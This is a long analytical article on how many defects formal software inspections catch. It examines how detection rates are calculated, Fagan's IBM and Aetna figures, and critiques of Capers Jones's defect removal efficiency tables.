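# How many defects formal software inspections catch

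## What a formal inspection is and how its detection rate is calculated

A formal software inspection is a planned review in which a small team reads a design, program or other development document to find defects before testing begins. Each member has a role and first studies the material alone. The team then meets to find defects, the author fixes them, and one member checks the fixes. A defect is a fault that makes the item depart from its specification or causes a malfunction. The usual measure of an inspection is its detection rate, which is the share of the item's defects that the inspection finds. Companies and researchers have published detection rates since 1976, ranging from under 20 percent to over 90 percent.

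Some of that spread comes from differences in how well people read, and some from how the rate is calculated. Nobody knows how many defects a real program contains, so every published rate uses a substitute for that number, and the substitute varies between studies.

### Who inspects what, and when

Michael Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, traces the method to his work as a hardware engineer at IBM. A mistake in silicon meant scrapping the parts, so he had teams of engineers read designs that had already passed exhaustive testing, and they found many defects the tests had missed. He moved to software in 1971 and tried the same approach on part of an operating system. Over three and a half years he varied the number of inspectors and their roles until further changes brought no improvement. This account comes from the method's inventor, who later sold training in it.

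In 1976 Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a team of four:

- The moderator runs the inspection. He must be a competent programmer, and preferably comes from an unrelated project.
- The designer produced the program's design.
- The coder, or implementor, turns the design into code.
- The tester writes or runs the tests.

If one person both designed and coded the program, that person acts as the designer, and a coder from a similar program takes the coder role. Each participant therefore reads the material with a different job in mind.

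IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for customers considering the method, places inspections after the initial design, after the detailed design and after coding. Exit criteria define when work is ready for inspection. A detailed design is ready when each of its statements corresponds to 3 to 10 lines of code, and code is ready when it first compiles without errors. All three inspections therefore come before anyone runs the program. The compiler has already exposed the syntax errors by the time of a code inspection, so they count toward neither the defects found nor the total used to calculate the detection rate.

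Fagan divides the work into five steps.

1. **Overview.** The designer explains the design to the whole team. Teams usually skip this step for code, because the same people have already inspected the design.
2. **Preparation.** Each participant studies the documents alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections turned up. Fagan expected this step to expose some flagrant errors but far fewer than the meeting.
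3. **Inspection meeting.** A reader paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others interrupt with questions, and they pursue a question only until they recognise an error. The moderator writes it down with its type and its severity, major or minor, and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
4. **Rework.** The author corrects the errors on the moderator's list.
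5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks that every item is resolved. If rework has changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

For the design inspection the reader is usually the coder, who describes how he would implement the design. IBM explains that authors who read out their own work may cover up an error with their own interpretation of it. Discussing solutions is banned because it would add another objective to the meeting. Fagan reports that adding even one significantly lowered the number of defects that teams found, though he gives no figures.

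Later versions differ in detail. IBM counts planning as a separate first step. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, a section of the agency's software handbook, gives the job of keeping the list to a recorder, separate from the reader, and allows an optional "third hour" afterwards for discussing solutions.

Inspectors read slowly. Fagan's rates for a design inspection are 100 statements an hour for preparation and 130 an hour for the meeting, counting instructions and declarations but not comments. At his rates, inspecting a thousand statements of operating-system design takes a team of four about 99 person-hours, including the overview and the rework, which is in line with his own total of 90 to 100. He limits a session to two hours because the team finds fewer errors after that. These speeds are part of the method, so a team that reads much faster is not doing a formal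 inspection.

### The formula and its missing number

Fagan calls the detection rate "error detection efficiency" and defines it as follows:

detection rate = errors found by the inspection ÷ total errors in the product before the inspection × 100

The numerator of the detection rate comes from the moderator's list. This is one practical difference from a walk-through, a looser review that the author usually leads. IBM notes that errors a reviewer finds beforehand and mentions to the author usually don't come up at a walk-through, whereas an inspection team records them all.

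People can distort the defect count. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, advises leaving out minor and cosmetic defects, because a team can improve its figures by nitpicking. Underreporting also distorts the figures. Programmers who expect managers to appraise them on inspection results have good reason to report fewer defects, and Fagan insisted that managers never use the results this way.

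The removal rate can be lower than the detection rate for the same work, because some defects are found but not repaired. NASA requires authors to repair major defects but lets them decide whether to repair minor ones. The chapter *Post-Release Defect Removal* in The Economics of Software Quality reports that software reaches customers with some defects that testers had found but nobody had repaired.

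The denominator of the detection rate is hard to determine because ordinary projects have no complete list of a program's defects. According to RIT's slides, people know only the defects that someone has found, so the known total grows as more are discovered. Researchers have three ways around this.

### Defects found later

Analysts most commonly estimate the total number of defects by adding those that testers and users find later to those the inspection found. The calculated detection rate is 100 percent on the day the inspection ends, since nobody has found any other defects yet, and can only fall as more are found.

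*Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives a simple example in which developers find 90 defects before release and customers report 10, so the rate is 90 percent. If customers then report another 20, the total rises to 120 and the rate falls to 75 percent. The original 90 percent was too high because it left out defects that customers had not yet reported. Even 75 percent would be too high if more defects remained undiscovered.

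The cut-off date therefore affects the rate. Jones stops counting defects 90 days after release. He notes that the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects project data, stops after 30 days and so reports higher rates. According to RIT, calculating the rate later makes it more meaningful but less useful to the project being measured.

The number of users also affects the calculated rate. Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues (2014), in *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems*, studied products of Avaya, a maker of business telephone systems. For one product, with 272,000 installations and upgrades since 2002, the number of defects that customers found rose linearly with the number of installed systems. This suggests that a product will show a better rate if it has few buyers than if it runs on thousands of sites. Krishnan also objects that rates based on customer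 reports ignore the number of users and the time on the market.

Real defects can also go uncounted at every stage of reporting. An Avaya customer must notice a problem and care enough to report it, and then service staff and developers screen the report. Fewer than 1 percent of service requests end up as counted defects, but most of the rest were presumably never defects, so this figure doesn't measure how many real defects were missed.

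The calculated rate can also be too low if the analyst counts defects that did not exist at the time of the inspection. RIT's slides illustrate this with an invented project whose developers find 16 defects during the design phase. Sorting the later finds by the phase in which they arose shows that 48 defects were present at that point, so the rate is 33 percent. Without the sorting, an analyst would divide by all 161 defects found from the design phase onwards and get 10 percent, even though most of those were coding mistakes made later. Bad fixes, which are new defects that people introduce while repairing old ones, cause the same error, as do defects inherited from an earlier release. On balance, late discovery still makes most published rates too high, because careful authors can sort defects by origin but cannot count those that nobody has reported.

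### Planted defects and overlapping reviewers

Experimenters can avoid the wait by fixing the total number of defects in advance. They put defects into a document, or pick a program whose defects are known from earlier work, and count how many each reader or team finds. The rate is then available at once and does not change later. However, it measures success at finding the chosen defects, which may be easier or harder to see than the ones programmers produce by accident. A list of defects from earlier work may also omit those that the earlier work missed.

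The remaining substitute, capture-recapture, requires neither waiting nor planting defects. Two reviewers read the same item separately, and the analyst estimates the total number of defects from how far their lists overlap. The less the lists overlap, the more defects probably remain. The method's weakness is that defects both reviewers tend to overlook appear on neither list, which makes the estimated total too low and the detection rate too high.

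### Four levels at which a rate can be stated

Two authors can also honestly report very different rates for the same project because one measures a single reader and the other a whole process. Suppose a project's design contains 40 defects. The design inspection finds 32 of them and leaves 8. Coding adds 60 more, so the code inspection starts with 68 and finds 34. Testing finds 24 of the remaining 34, and 10 reach the customers.

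| Check | Defects found | Defects present | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader of the design, working alone | 14 | 40 | 35% |
| Design inspection, whole team | 32 | 40 | 80% |
| Code inspection, whole team | 34 | 68 | 50% |
| Both inspections together | 66 | 100 | 66% |
| Inspections and testing, up to release | 90 | 100 | 90% |

All five figures are correct, and a writer in search of a headline could pick any of them.

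Fagan's best-known figures are combined rates, which correspond to the table's row for both inspections together. He reports that design and code inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during one systems-programming development, and 82 percent in a program at the insurer Aetna. He adds that the separate rates in the first case are "of course, less than 66 percent". This must be true of the code inspection, but it is true of the design inspection only if the analyst divides by all the project's errors, including those the coders had not yet made. Fagan's own formula divides by the errors present before the inspection, so a design inspection's rate can be higher than the combined rate, as it is in the table.

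Jones's 90 percent belongs in the bottom row. His measure, defect removal efficiency, covers everything developers do before release, so a series of weak checks can score well on it. In one of his examples, four kinds of testing each find between 35 and 42 percent of the defects that reach them. If each finds that share of the defects the previous ones left, the four together remove about 86 percent, before allowing for bad fixes. They remove less if they tend to miss the same defects.

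### Running the formula backwards

An organisation that trusts its detection rate can use it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. In Fagan's example, an inspection with a 50 percent detection rate found 10 errors in a module, a self-contained part of a program, so about 10 must remain. In general, the number remaining is the number found, multiplied by (100 − rate) and divided by the rate. If the rate were 25 percent, finding 10 errors would mean that 30 remained.

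Fagan wanted managers to act on such estimates. He ranks modules by errors found per thousand lines, and for the module with the highest rate, 4 errors in 128 lines, he suggests a second inspection, a complete rewrite or harder testing. Finding many errors in a module is therefore a sign that more remain.

Fagan notes that this inference requires the detection rate to be fairly constant from one inspection to the next. Otherwise, a module may top the list only because it had the best readers. RIT similarly warns that a low count can mean either good work or an inspection that missed defects.

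An error in the rate also causes a much larger error in the estimate. With the 90 defects in Jones's example, a manager who believes the rate is 90 percent expects 10 more. If the rate is actually 75 percent, 30 remain, three times as many.

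## Fagan's figures from IBM and Aetna, 1976 to 1986

The often-quoted detection rate of 82 percent comes from a single program. Two programmers at the insurer Aetna Life and Casualty wrote it in June 1975 in COBOL, a language for business software. Fagan published the result in 1976, along with a rate of about two thirds for systems programming at IBM. In 1986 he reported rates from over 50 percent to 93 percent for other projects.

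### The Aetna program

The Aetna program had eight modules and 4,439 statements. The data processing department worked as usual except that it added a design inspection and a code inspection, with three to five people taking part. The team covered 652 statements an hour in its design meetings and 539 in its code meetings, so the two inspections took about 15 hours of meetings. Fagan recommends 100 to 150 statements an hour for systems programs, but he expects much higher speeds for business applications.

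Fagan then counted the defects that turned up later, in unit test (where programmers test each module separately), acceptance test (the trial before the program goes into use) and the first six months of use. He gives them per thousand non-commentary source statements (KNCSS). Multiplying his figures by 4.439 gives the approximate numbers of defects.

| Stage | Defects per KNCSS | Share of total | Approximate number |
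|---|---|---|---|
| Design and code inspections | 38 | 82% | 169 |
| Unit test and preparation for acceptance test | 8 | 18% | 35 |
| Acceptance test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| First six months of use | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 100% | 204 |

Briand, El Emam and colleagues collected published detection rates to build an industry benchmark in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (1997). They read the 46 as the number of defects in the whole program. Fagan's column heading contradicts this, and his percentages are weaker evidence against it. If the inspectors had found exactly 38 of 46 defects, the rate would be 82.6 percent, which rounds to 83, but he prints 82. A count of 167 out of 203 would produce every figure in his table after rounding.

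The misreading doesn't change the rate, but it changes how much evidence appears to support it. With 46 defects, a standard 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from 69 to 91 percent. With 204, it runs from 77 to 87 percent. Both intervals assume that each defect is found or missed independently, but defects in one small program read by one team tend to be found or missed together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

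### Systems programming and the rate for one inspection

Fagan's other figure from 1976, two thirds, comes from "one case in systems programming", for which he gives neither the size of the project nor the number of defects. His total includes only defects found by the end of development, whereas Aetna's also includes those found in six months of use.

Fagan gives no separate rates for the individual inspections on either project, saying only that each one alone found less than 66 percent of defects. Anyone planning a single code inspection needs the rate for code inspections alone, and the model by Briand and colleagues needs one rate for design inspections and another for code inspections.

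The combined rate gives a rough detection rate for each inspection if both have the same rate *p* and every defect is already present at the design inspection. The design inspection then misses a share 1 − *p* of the defects, and the code inspection misses the same share of those, so together they miss (1 − *p*)². For a combined rate of 66 percent, (1 − *p*)² is 0.34 and *p* is about 42 percent. For Aetna's 82 percent, *p* is about 58 percent.

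The second assumption is certainly wrong, because coders introduce defects of their own. Inspectors get only one chance at those, so each inspection must do better than 42 or 58 percent to reach the same combined rate. If half of all defects arise during coding, the combined rate is ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²) + ½*p*, which gives these results:

| Combined rate | Each inspection, if all defects exist at the design stage | Each inspection, if half arise in coding |
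|---|---|---|
| 66% (systems programming) | 42% | 54% |
| 82% (Aetna) | 58% | 72% |

The two inspections may also have differed in effectiveness. If every defect was present from the start, a design inspection that found 70 percent and a code inspection that found 40 percent of the remainder would also combine to 82 percent. The second team may have had a harder task, because much the same people attend both inspections and may be inclined to overlook in the code the defects they missed in the design. In that case the first inspection did better than the calculation implies and the second did worse.

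Fagan also reports a comparison that doesn't require knowing the total number of defects. He put part of a large operating-system component, which three programmers designed and 13 coded, through inspections. In equivalent testing afterwards, it showed 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than a sample reviewed in walk-throughs, which are less formal. If both samples started with equally many defects, the inspections left about 6 for every 10 that the walk-throughs left. The comparison doesn't show what share of defects either method finds.

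In the same study, Fagan tried to allow for the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know someone is studying them. He checked his productivity figures against a random control sample of later work, done when inspections had become routine. He describes no such check for the detection rate at Aetna, where inspections were new.

### The 1986 cases

Fagan was at IBM's Watson research centre when he published his second paper, *Advances in software inspections* (1986). It claims that inspection usually detects more defects than machine testing, and at lower cost. Briand and colleagues summarise three of the projects he reported. At IBM Respond in the United Kingdom, seven programmers wrote a program of 6,271 lines in PL/I, an IBM programming language, and inspections found 93 percent of the defects detected over the product's life. Standard Bank of South Africa and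 American Express each found over 50 percent without trained moderators.

| Project | Published | Size | Detection rate, inspections combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna | 1976 | 4,439 statements | 82% |
| IBM systems programming | 1976 | not given | about 66% |
| IBM Respond | 1986 | 6,271 lines | 93% |
| American Express | 1986 | 13,000 lines | over 50% |
| Standard Bank of South Africa | 1986 | 143,000 lines | over 50% |

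If the Respond figure also combines two equally good inspections, each caught about 74 percent of the defects present under the first assumption above, or about 88 percent if half the defects arose in coding.

Trained moderators may account for the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table, but so may program size or the type of software. Training is the obvious explanation, and Fagan would agree, since he wrote in his history of the method that many companies execute inspections poorly and get results that are positive "but well below their potential". Size is the most conspicuous other difference. The two highest rates come from the two smallest programs, and Standard Bank's program was about 32 times as large as Aetna's. A handful of people can understand the whole of a program of 4,000 statements, but in a system of 143,000 lines, many defects may lie in the connections between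 parts that different teams inspected. None of these companies ran the same kind of project with and without trained moderators, so the figures cannot separate the effects of training, size and type of software.

"Over 50 percent" could mean 51 percent or 70 percent, so the size of the gap is also uncertain.

### How much one small program can establish

At Aetna, a few people reading a design and its code found about 169 defects before anyone ran the program, nearly five times as many as were found afterwards. That comparison with testing doesn't depend on the total number of defects, which is unknown.

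The 82 percent rate is more sensitive to undiscovered defects. It is based on 204 known defects, and would fall to 79 percent if 10 more had gone undiscovered, 75 percent if 20 had, and 67 percent if 50 had.

Fagan can point to the absence of any defect in the acceptance test or in six months of use. How much that is worth depends on how thoroughly people tested and used the program, which he doesn't describe. The absence is also a little puzzling given the other test results. In Jones's example of successive kinds of testing, each kind finds about 40 percent of the defects that reach it. If Aetna's unit test and preparation for acceptance test had together found 40 percent, then about 89 defects had reached them and 53 were left, which would put the inspection rate at 66 percent. An acceptance test of the same strength would then have found about 21 of the 53, but it found none. Either the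 programmers' own tests caught nearly everything, which two people could perhaps manage on a program this small, or the acceptance test and the users barely exercised the program, and the published figures fit both explanations.

Comparing inspectors with testers is also difficult because inspectors can record problems that no test would reveal. In Fagan's sample list of errors from a different program, three of the seven entries are minor, including a comment that needs expanding and a redundant check that has no effect on the output. His Aetna table doesn't separate major errors from minor ones. If the inspectors' finds there had the same mix, and everything the testers found was major, the inspectors caught about 73 percent of the major defects.

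That is an illustration from a list of seven, and the true mix at Aetna may have been quite different. Fagan does say that 51 percent of the defects the inspectors found were logic errors, and that most of these were missing logic rather than wrong logic. So at least half of the defects found concerned what the program did. Inspectors should also be good at catching omissions, because an inspector who has the specification can notice that the code does not handle some case, while a tester who derives tests from the code has no branch there to try.

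The number of projects matters more than the number of defects for estimating a general rate. Two hundred defects are enough to estimate fairly well how this team did on this program, but the interval of 77 to 87 percent doesn't account for differences between teams. Fagan cautioned that IBM's operating-system results "cannot be considered representative of every situation", since they depend on many factors. His caution covers only IBM's figures, which he describes as coming from representative samples, but it applies more strongly to Aetna's, because nobody chose that program as a sample.

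### How the figure became a general claim

Fagan cites an IBM marketing newsletter of March 1976, "Program inspections at Aetna", as his source for the Aetna case. An automated estimating program had forecast 62 programmer-days for designing, coding and unit testing the Aetna program, but the work took 46.5, including the inspection meetings. Nobody had found a defect in six months of use. Fagan recalls that IBM asked him to promote inspections in its other divisions and eventually to share them with a few large customers. A customer whose inspections had gone badly would probably not have appeared in the newsletter. Published data on inspections generally has the same bias, and Briand and colleagues expect their own data to come from companies that have had some success with inspections.

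IBM's customer manual was more restrained than its newsletter. In it, IBM told readers that each installation must evaluate the technique's usefulness for its own environment and adapt the checklists and time estimates to suit.

Those qualifications are easy to lose because Fagan's term "error detection efficiency" sounds like a fixed property of the method, and a percentage is easy to repeat without naming the program it came from. The claim had also grown by the time it reached general readers. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, cites "plenty of studies" as finding that inspections can catch "fully 90%" of software errors before the first test. The Chicago Software Process Improvement Network, in a meeting notice, put the share at more than 90 percent of "lifecycle operational defects", meaning those that cause a malfunction. Fagan's original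 class was broader and also included departures from the specification.

Neither passage mentions Aetna. The 90 percent figure may have more than one origin, but only IBM Respond exceeded it among the five projects in the table.

Fagan maintains that by 1976 the process had "produced repeatable results". His published rates range from over 50 percent to 93 percent, and they don't obviously support this claim unless the weaker teams were not really carrying out the process. That may be true in some cases, but if a low rate is itself the evidence of poor execution, no result could count against the method. A fair test would record how well each team followed the procedure, including the moderator's training, the preparation time and the reading speed, before anyone knew how many defects the team had missed.

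## Capers Jones's tables of defect removal efficiency

Each of Fagan's rates describes one project. Capers Jones, an American consultant who has written about software measurement for decades, published averages for the whole industry. In 2011 he put the average defect removal efficiency of a single formal design inspection at 87 percent and that of a single formal code inspection at 85 percent. Of Fagan's five projects, only IBM Respond could have matched these rates, and only if about half of its defects arose during coding.

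Jones worked at IBM as a manager and researcher and at the ITT Corporation as assistant director of programming technology, according to the biography published with one of his essays (Jones, 1996). He then founded Software Productivity Research, a consultancy whose clients supplied his data. He also offers Software Risk Master, a tool that predicts a project's quality. His figures are therefore part of his business, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to check where they came from.

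### What the measure counts

Jones traces defect removal efficiency to IBM in the 1970s. Applications were growing, and IBM began to record the defects that people found in requirements, design documents, source code and user manuals, along with bad fixes. He isn't consistent about the date. In the abstract of his 1996 article, Jones wrote that many top companies had used the measure since the 1960s. The definition is simple:

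removal efficiency = defects removed before release ÷ (defects removed before release + defects customers report in the first 90 days) × 100

The 30-day cut-off of the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group gives higher figures, but even 90 days is too short to reveal most defects in a product with few users. Ganssle's *Latent Defects* (2012), an article for embedded systems engineers, draws on one of Jones's reports and on data that Jones sent privately. According to those figures, a single user finds 12 percent of the remaining bugs in a 100,000-line product in the first year, while ten million users find 90 percent.

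Suppose a product began with 1,000 defects and the developers removed 850, a true efficiency of 85 percent. With ten million users, 135 of the remaining 150 defects are found within a year, and the calculated efficiency is 86 percent. With one user, only 18 are found, and the calculated efficiency is 98 percent. Counting for only 90 days would give a higher figure in both cases.

Customers who are slow to install a release have the same effect as few customers. The testing consultant Michael Bolton, replying to a reader of DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, describes a client whose managers tracked escaped defects for six months after each release. The customers were large corporations that typically took a year to reach a pilot installation and up to two years to reach a full one. Bug reports arrived in large numbers only then, after the developers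 and managers had moved on to other projects.

### Function points and defect potentials

Jones reports defects per function point, a unit of software size that reflects what a program does for its users. Analysts count the program's inputs, outputs, queries, files and links to other programs, and weight each by its complexity. Allan Albrecht and his colleagues at IBM devised the unit, and IBM released it to the public in 1978.

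In *Software Quality Metrics*, Jones (2012) explains why he prefers function points to lines of code. In his example, the same application takes 2,000 lines in C or 1,000 in Java. Both versions have 10 requirements defects, 20 design defects, 3 defects in the manuals and 2 bad fixes, but the C version has 30 coding defects and the Java version 15. The C version has more defects in total, 65 against 50, but fewer per thousand lines, 32.5 against 50, because the same non-coding defects are spread over twice as many lines. Both versions come to 20 function points, so the C version has 3.25 defects per function point and the Java version 2.50, which correctly ranks the C version as worse.

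The total number of defects that a project produces is what Jones calls its defect potential. He divides it by origin and gives these approximate US averages for 2011:

| Origin | Defects per function point | Delivered to customers | Removed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Code | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| User documents | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
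| Bad fixes | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Total | 5.00 | 0.75 | 85% |

The 85 percent in the bottom row is his national average for all the reviews and tests developers do before release, taken together. It is unrelated to the 85 percent he gives for a code inspection. He reports a range from below 80 percent to about 99 percent for individual projects.

Jones doesn't explain which defects his figures for delivered defects include. If he measured removal efficiency by his own formula, the 0.75 defects per function point are those that customers reported within 90 days. If they are all the defects that remained, he needed some way to count defects that nobody had reported.

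### The rates for inspections in 2011 and 2012

The same article of 2011 gives a minimum, an average and a maximum for each way of finding defects. For reviews by people the values are:

| Review | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal design inspection | 65% | 87% | 97% |
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Formal requirements inspection | 50% | 78% | 90% |
| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
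| Desk checking (a programmer reading his own code) | 25% | 45% | 55% |

Testing does worse, with 14 of the 17 kinds of test in the list averaging 45 percent or less. Jones concludes that testing alone can't produce good software, and that a project also needs inspections and automated code analysis to remove more than 95 percent of its defects.

Jones describes these values as measured ranges, but some are hard to reconcile with measurement. Regression testing, which checks that changes haven't broken existing functions, has a minimum of 35 percent, an average of 35 and a maximum of 45. An arithmetic mean can equal the minimum only if every value is the same, so the row must contain rounded estimates or use some other kind of average. In the text he writes that formal design and code inspections are more than 65 percent efficient, but his minimum for code inspections is 60.

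Jones also went on to use rates below his own minimums. In a June 2012 worked example for a project of 1,000 function points, he set static analysis (software that searches code for faults without running it) at 55 percent, regression testing at 12 percent and performance testing at 10 percent. His minimums in 2011 were 65, 35 and 30 percent. The example may describe an invented weak project, but then the 2011 figures aren't true minimums.

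His wording about inspections grew stronger over the same years. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, cites Jones as saying that formal inspections alone "can exceed 60%". In 2011 Jones wrote that they "often top 85%". By the end of 2012, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, he wrote that they were "consistently topping 85%", citing more than 40 years of data. A method with an average of 85 percent and a minimum of 60 doesn't consistently exceed 85. Fagan began his software trials only in 1971, so a 40-year record would have to start with his first attempts.

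### Lower figures in earlier versions

Programmers may know an older set of numbers better. Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* (second edition, 2004), a widely read handbook on programming, has a table of detection rates that McConnell adapted partly from Jones's publications of 1986 and 1996. The publisher's extract, O'Reilly's *Relative Effectiveness of Quality Techniques*, opens with the assurance that many techniques' effectiveness "is known". The two sets compare as follows:

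| Inspection | *Code Complete*: lowest, typical, highest | Jones in 2011: minimum, average, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Formal code inspection | 45%, 60%, 70% | 60%, 85%, 96% |
| Formal design inspection | 45%, 55%, 65% | 65%, 87%, 97% |

For design inspections, the highest efficiency in the handbook equals the lowest in the 2011 table. For code inspections, the 2011 average is 15 percentage points above the handbook's maximum. Code inspections have a higher efficiency than design inspections in the handbook but a lower one in the 2011 table.

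Kevin Burke, a programmer who redrew McConnell's chart for his blog, quotes McConnell's summary that no technique has a "modal rate" above 75 percent. The modal rate is the most common one, whereas Jones gives an average. This difference can't explain the gap, because an average can't exceed the highest value, and the handbook's highest value for code inspections is 70 percent.

McConnell's adaptation isn't the cause either, since Jones's 1996 article has low figures too. An unsigned spreadsheet, *Impact of combining code/design reviews*, reproduces them. Jones considered four formal methods (design inspection, code inspection, quality assurance and testing) and gave the share of defects that projects found with each combination:

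| Formal methods in use | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| One of the four | 32–45% | 45–60% | 55–68% |
| Two | 50–70% | 65–85% | 75–90% |
| Three | 75–85% | 87–97% | 93–99% |
| All four | 95% | 99% | 99.99% |

These must be totals for whole projects, because even projects without any formal method found 40 percent of their defects. Projects whose only formal method was code inspection therefore typically found no more than 60 percent of their defects, and 68 percent at best, including those found by informal checking. An inspection that found 85 percent of the defects in the code would by itself have put almost any project above those totals.

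Jones's rate for a single inspection rose sharply between 1996 and 2011, but his totals for projects that used every method fell. In 1996 he gave a median of 99 percent for projects that used all four methods. In 2011 he gave about 99 percent as the maximum he had observed for any project.

### Possible reasons for the rise

In the 2011 article, Jones doesn't explain the increase or mention the earlier figures. The simplest explanation is that teams got better at inspecting, but they would have had to improve so much that the average team in 2011 outperformed the best team in the older table. He doesn't point to any change in method that could have done this. Tools and training did improve over those years, but he doesn't credit them with the increase.

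A change in the sample is more plausible. If the later figures came mainly from companies with long experience of inspections, they would be higher even if no company had improved. Jones could also have changed what he counted. His 2011 table of defect origins shows that projects remove 95 percent of coding defects but only 77 percent of requirements defects. A rate for code inspections that counted only coding defects would probably be higher than one that also counted requirements defects already built into the code.

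A figure for two inspections combined may also have turned into a figure for each. IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects* summarises the 1996 article as finding that design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70 percent. Only one of the spreadsheet's six combinations of two methods has a worst case of 70 percent, so that row is very likely the one for the two inspections. Its median is 85 percent. The 2011 article gives 85 percent as the average for a code inspection alone, but a worked example in it still gives 85 percent for design and code inspections together. If two inspections found 87 and 85 percent separately and missed defects independently, together they would find about 98 percent of the defects that both could have found.

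This is a conjecture from matching numbers, and the match could be a coincidence, because Jones uses 85 percent in many places. Only he could confirm it. But it would explain the size of the jump and why totals for whole projects did not rise with it.

### The 13,000 projects

People usually cite "more than 13,000 projects" as the evidence behind the tables. In the 2011 article, Jones gives that number for the national averages by origin, but he gives no number of projects for the table of inspection rates, either in total or for any row. Readers therefore can't tell how many inspections the 85 percent figure for code inspections is based on.

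In an earlier post on DevelopSense, Bolton tracked the number of projects reported in Jones's slides. In 2002 Jones reported about 12,000 projects and said that 75 new ones arrived each month. The total was 12,500 in 2005 and 2008, and 13,500 in 2010, 2012 and 2013, by which time the stated intake was 50 to 75 a month. Even 50 a month would have added 6,600 projects in 11 years, but the total rose by about 1,500.

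Bolton understates one of the gaps. He counts 21 months between the presentations of January 2008 and November 2010, and concludes that the increase of 1,000 almost fits the lower rate. They were 33 months apart, so the increase should have been at least 1,650. One of his readers suggests an innocent explanation, that projects also dropped out of the collection. That could be right, though Jones's slides don't mention this.

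Bolton collected seven versions of a slide on average US software quality, dated from 2000 to 2013, most of them from talks that Jones presented as surveys of the state of the art in that year. The figures were the same in all seven. One of the figures he mentions, 1.25 design defects per function point, is also in the 2011 table. Programming changed a good deal in those 13 years, and thousands of new projects would normally change an average at least in the second decimal place. Jones may have reused an old slide, in which case its date doesn't show how old the data are.

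The selection of projects is better documented, because Jones described it in his books. In the 1997 edition of *Applied Software Measurement*, he wrote that his information came from projects that used formal design and code inspections and full testing. He called such data "clearly biased", since very few companies track defects precisely enough over a product's life. In the 2008 edition he wrote that only a few leading companies have such data, and named IBM, Motorola and AT&T.

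A handful of unusually careful firms supplied the numbers that Jones presents as US averages. His own remarks suggest that the true average is lower, since he writes that companies that don't measure removal efficiency are usually well below 85 percent when he studies them. If few companies measure it, the average for all companies can't be 85 percent unless those few are extraordinarily large.

The same doubt applies to inspections. Companies that record every defect from design through customer use are likely to train their moderators and hold their teams to the proper reading speed. Their rates could be accurate and still be a poor guide to the results at a company that has just started inspections.

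### How the rate for one step was isolated

Calculating removal efficiency up to release requires only two defect counts, one before release and one after. Calculating it for a single code inspection requires following the same code through every later test and 90 days of use, and determining whether each defect found later was already there when the inspectors read the code.

Jones says that bad fixes, defects inherited from earlier releases, invalid reports and defects that developers find themselves after release make the measure "tricky". He gives no rule for dealing with any of them, and he doesn't explain how he combined the records of companies that may have used different rules. Without that information, nobody can repeat the calculation, even with access to the same companies.

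One could avoid all this work by dividing the number of defects the inspection found by the defect potential, which is the number a project of that size is expected to have. The result would then depend on how Jones arrived at the potential. Bolton noticed that in 1997 Jones defined it as the sum of all defects found, and in 2008 as the "probable number". He asked what model produces a probable number and found no answer in the books.

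### Calculated numbers among the measured ones

In a 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code, the software engineering researcher Derek M. Jones (no relation to Capers Jones) objects that most of the numbers in the tables of the third edition of *Applied Software Measurement* are estimates calculated from other numbers. His example is a telephone switching system that a manufacturer is supposed to have built in ten programming languages. Capers Jones discloses, five pages before the table, that two of the ten versions were modelled. The table gives all ten a size of exactly 1,500 function points, although the original sizes ran from about 1,300 to 1,750.

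Derek Jones plotted the defect totals against lines of code and concluded that Capers Jones had calculated them. Arithmetic on the same table confirms this. All ten versions have exactly 20 coding defects per thousand lines, from assembly, the lowest-level language, with 7,500 defects in 375,000 lines, to Smalltalk, the highest-level, with 630 in 31,500. Every version also has exactly 1.00 requirements defects and 0.60 user document defects per function point, matching Capers Jones's table of national averages. Design defects are 1.25 per function point in the six older languages, again the national average, and 1.35 in the other four. Bad fixes are 9 percent of all other defects in every version.

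Real projects would not agree this closely. The table comes from applying four or five rules of thumb to the size of each version. Yet in 2012 Capers Jones printed a companion table on the same ten versions, with effort figures to two decimal places, and wrote that it came from "an actual consulting study". The study may well have taken place, and some of the program sizes may be real, but readers of the 2012 article cannot tell which numbers were measured.

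Derek Jones's example is about defect totals and effort, so it doesn't prove that Capers Jones calculated the inspection rates in the same way. Derek Jones also finds the book's commentary useful. But his example does show that figures in Capers Jones's tables can look like measurements when they aren't. This matters for detection rates because their denominator is a defect total. If Capers Jones used counted totals, the rates describe the few companies that kept such counts. If he used totals like the ones for the telephone system, a rate of 85 percent partly reflects his assumption about how many defects there should have been.

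Academic researchers were wary of his figures earlier. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil reviewed models for predicting defects in 1999, and *Defects Density*, lecture slides by yegor256, quotes them describing one of Jones's benchmarks as "reportedly based on large amounts of data". The word "reportedly" suggests that they too were relying on his word for the data. They also warned against his proposal to treat the number of faults in a program as a guide to how often it fails, which they said had failed empirical testing, though that argument is separate from the one about inspections.

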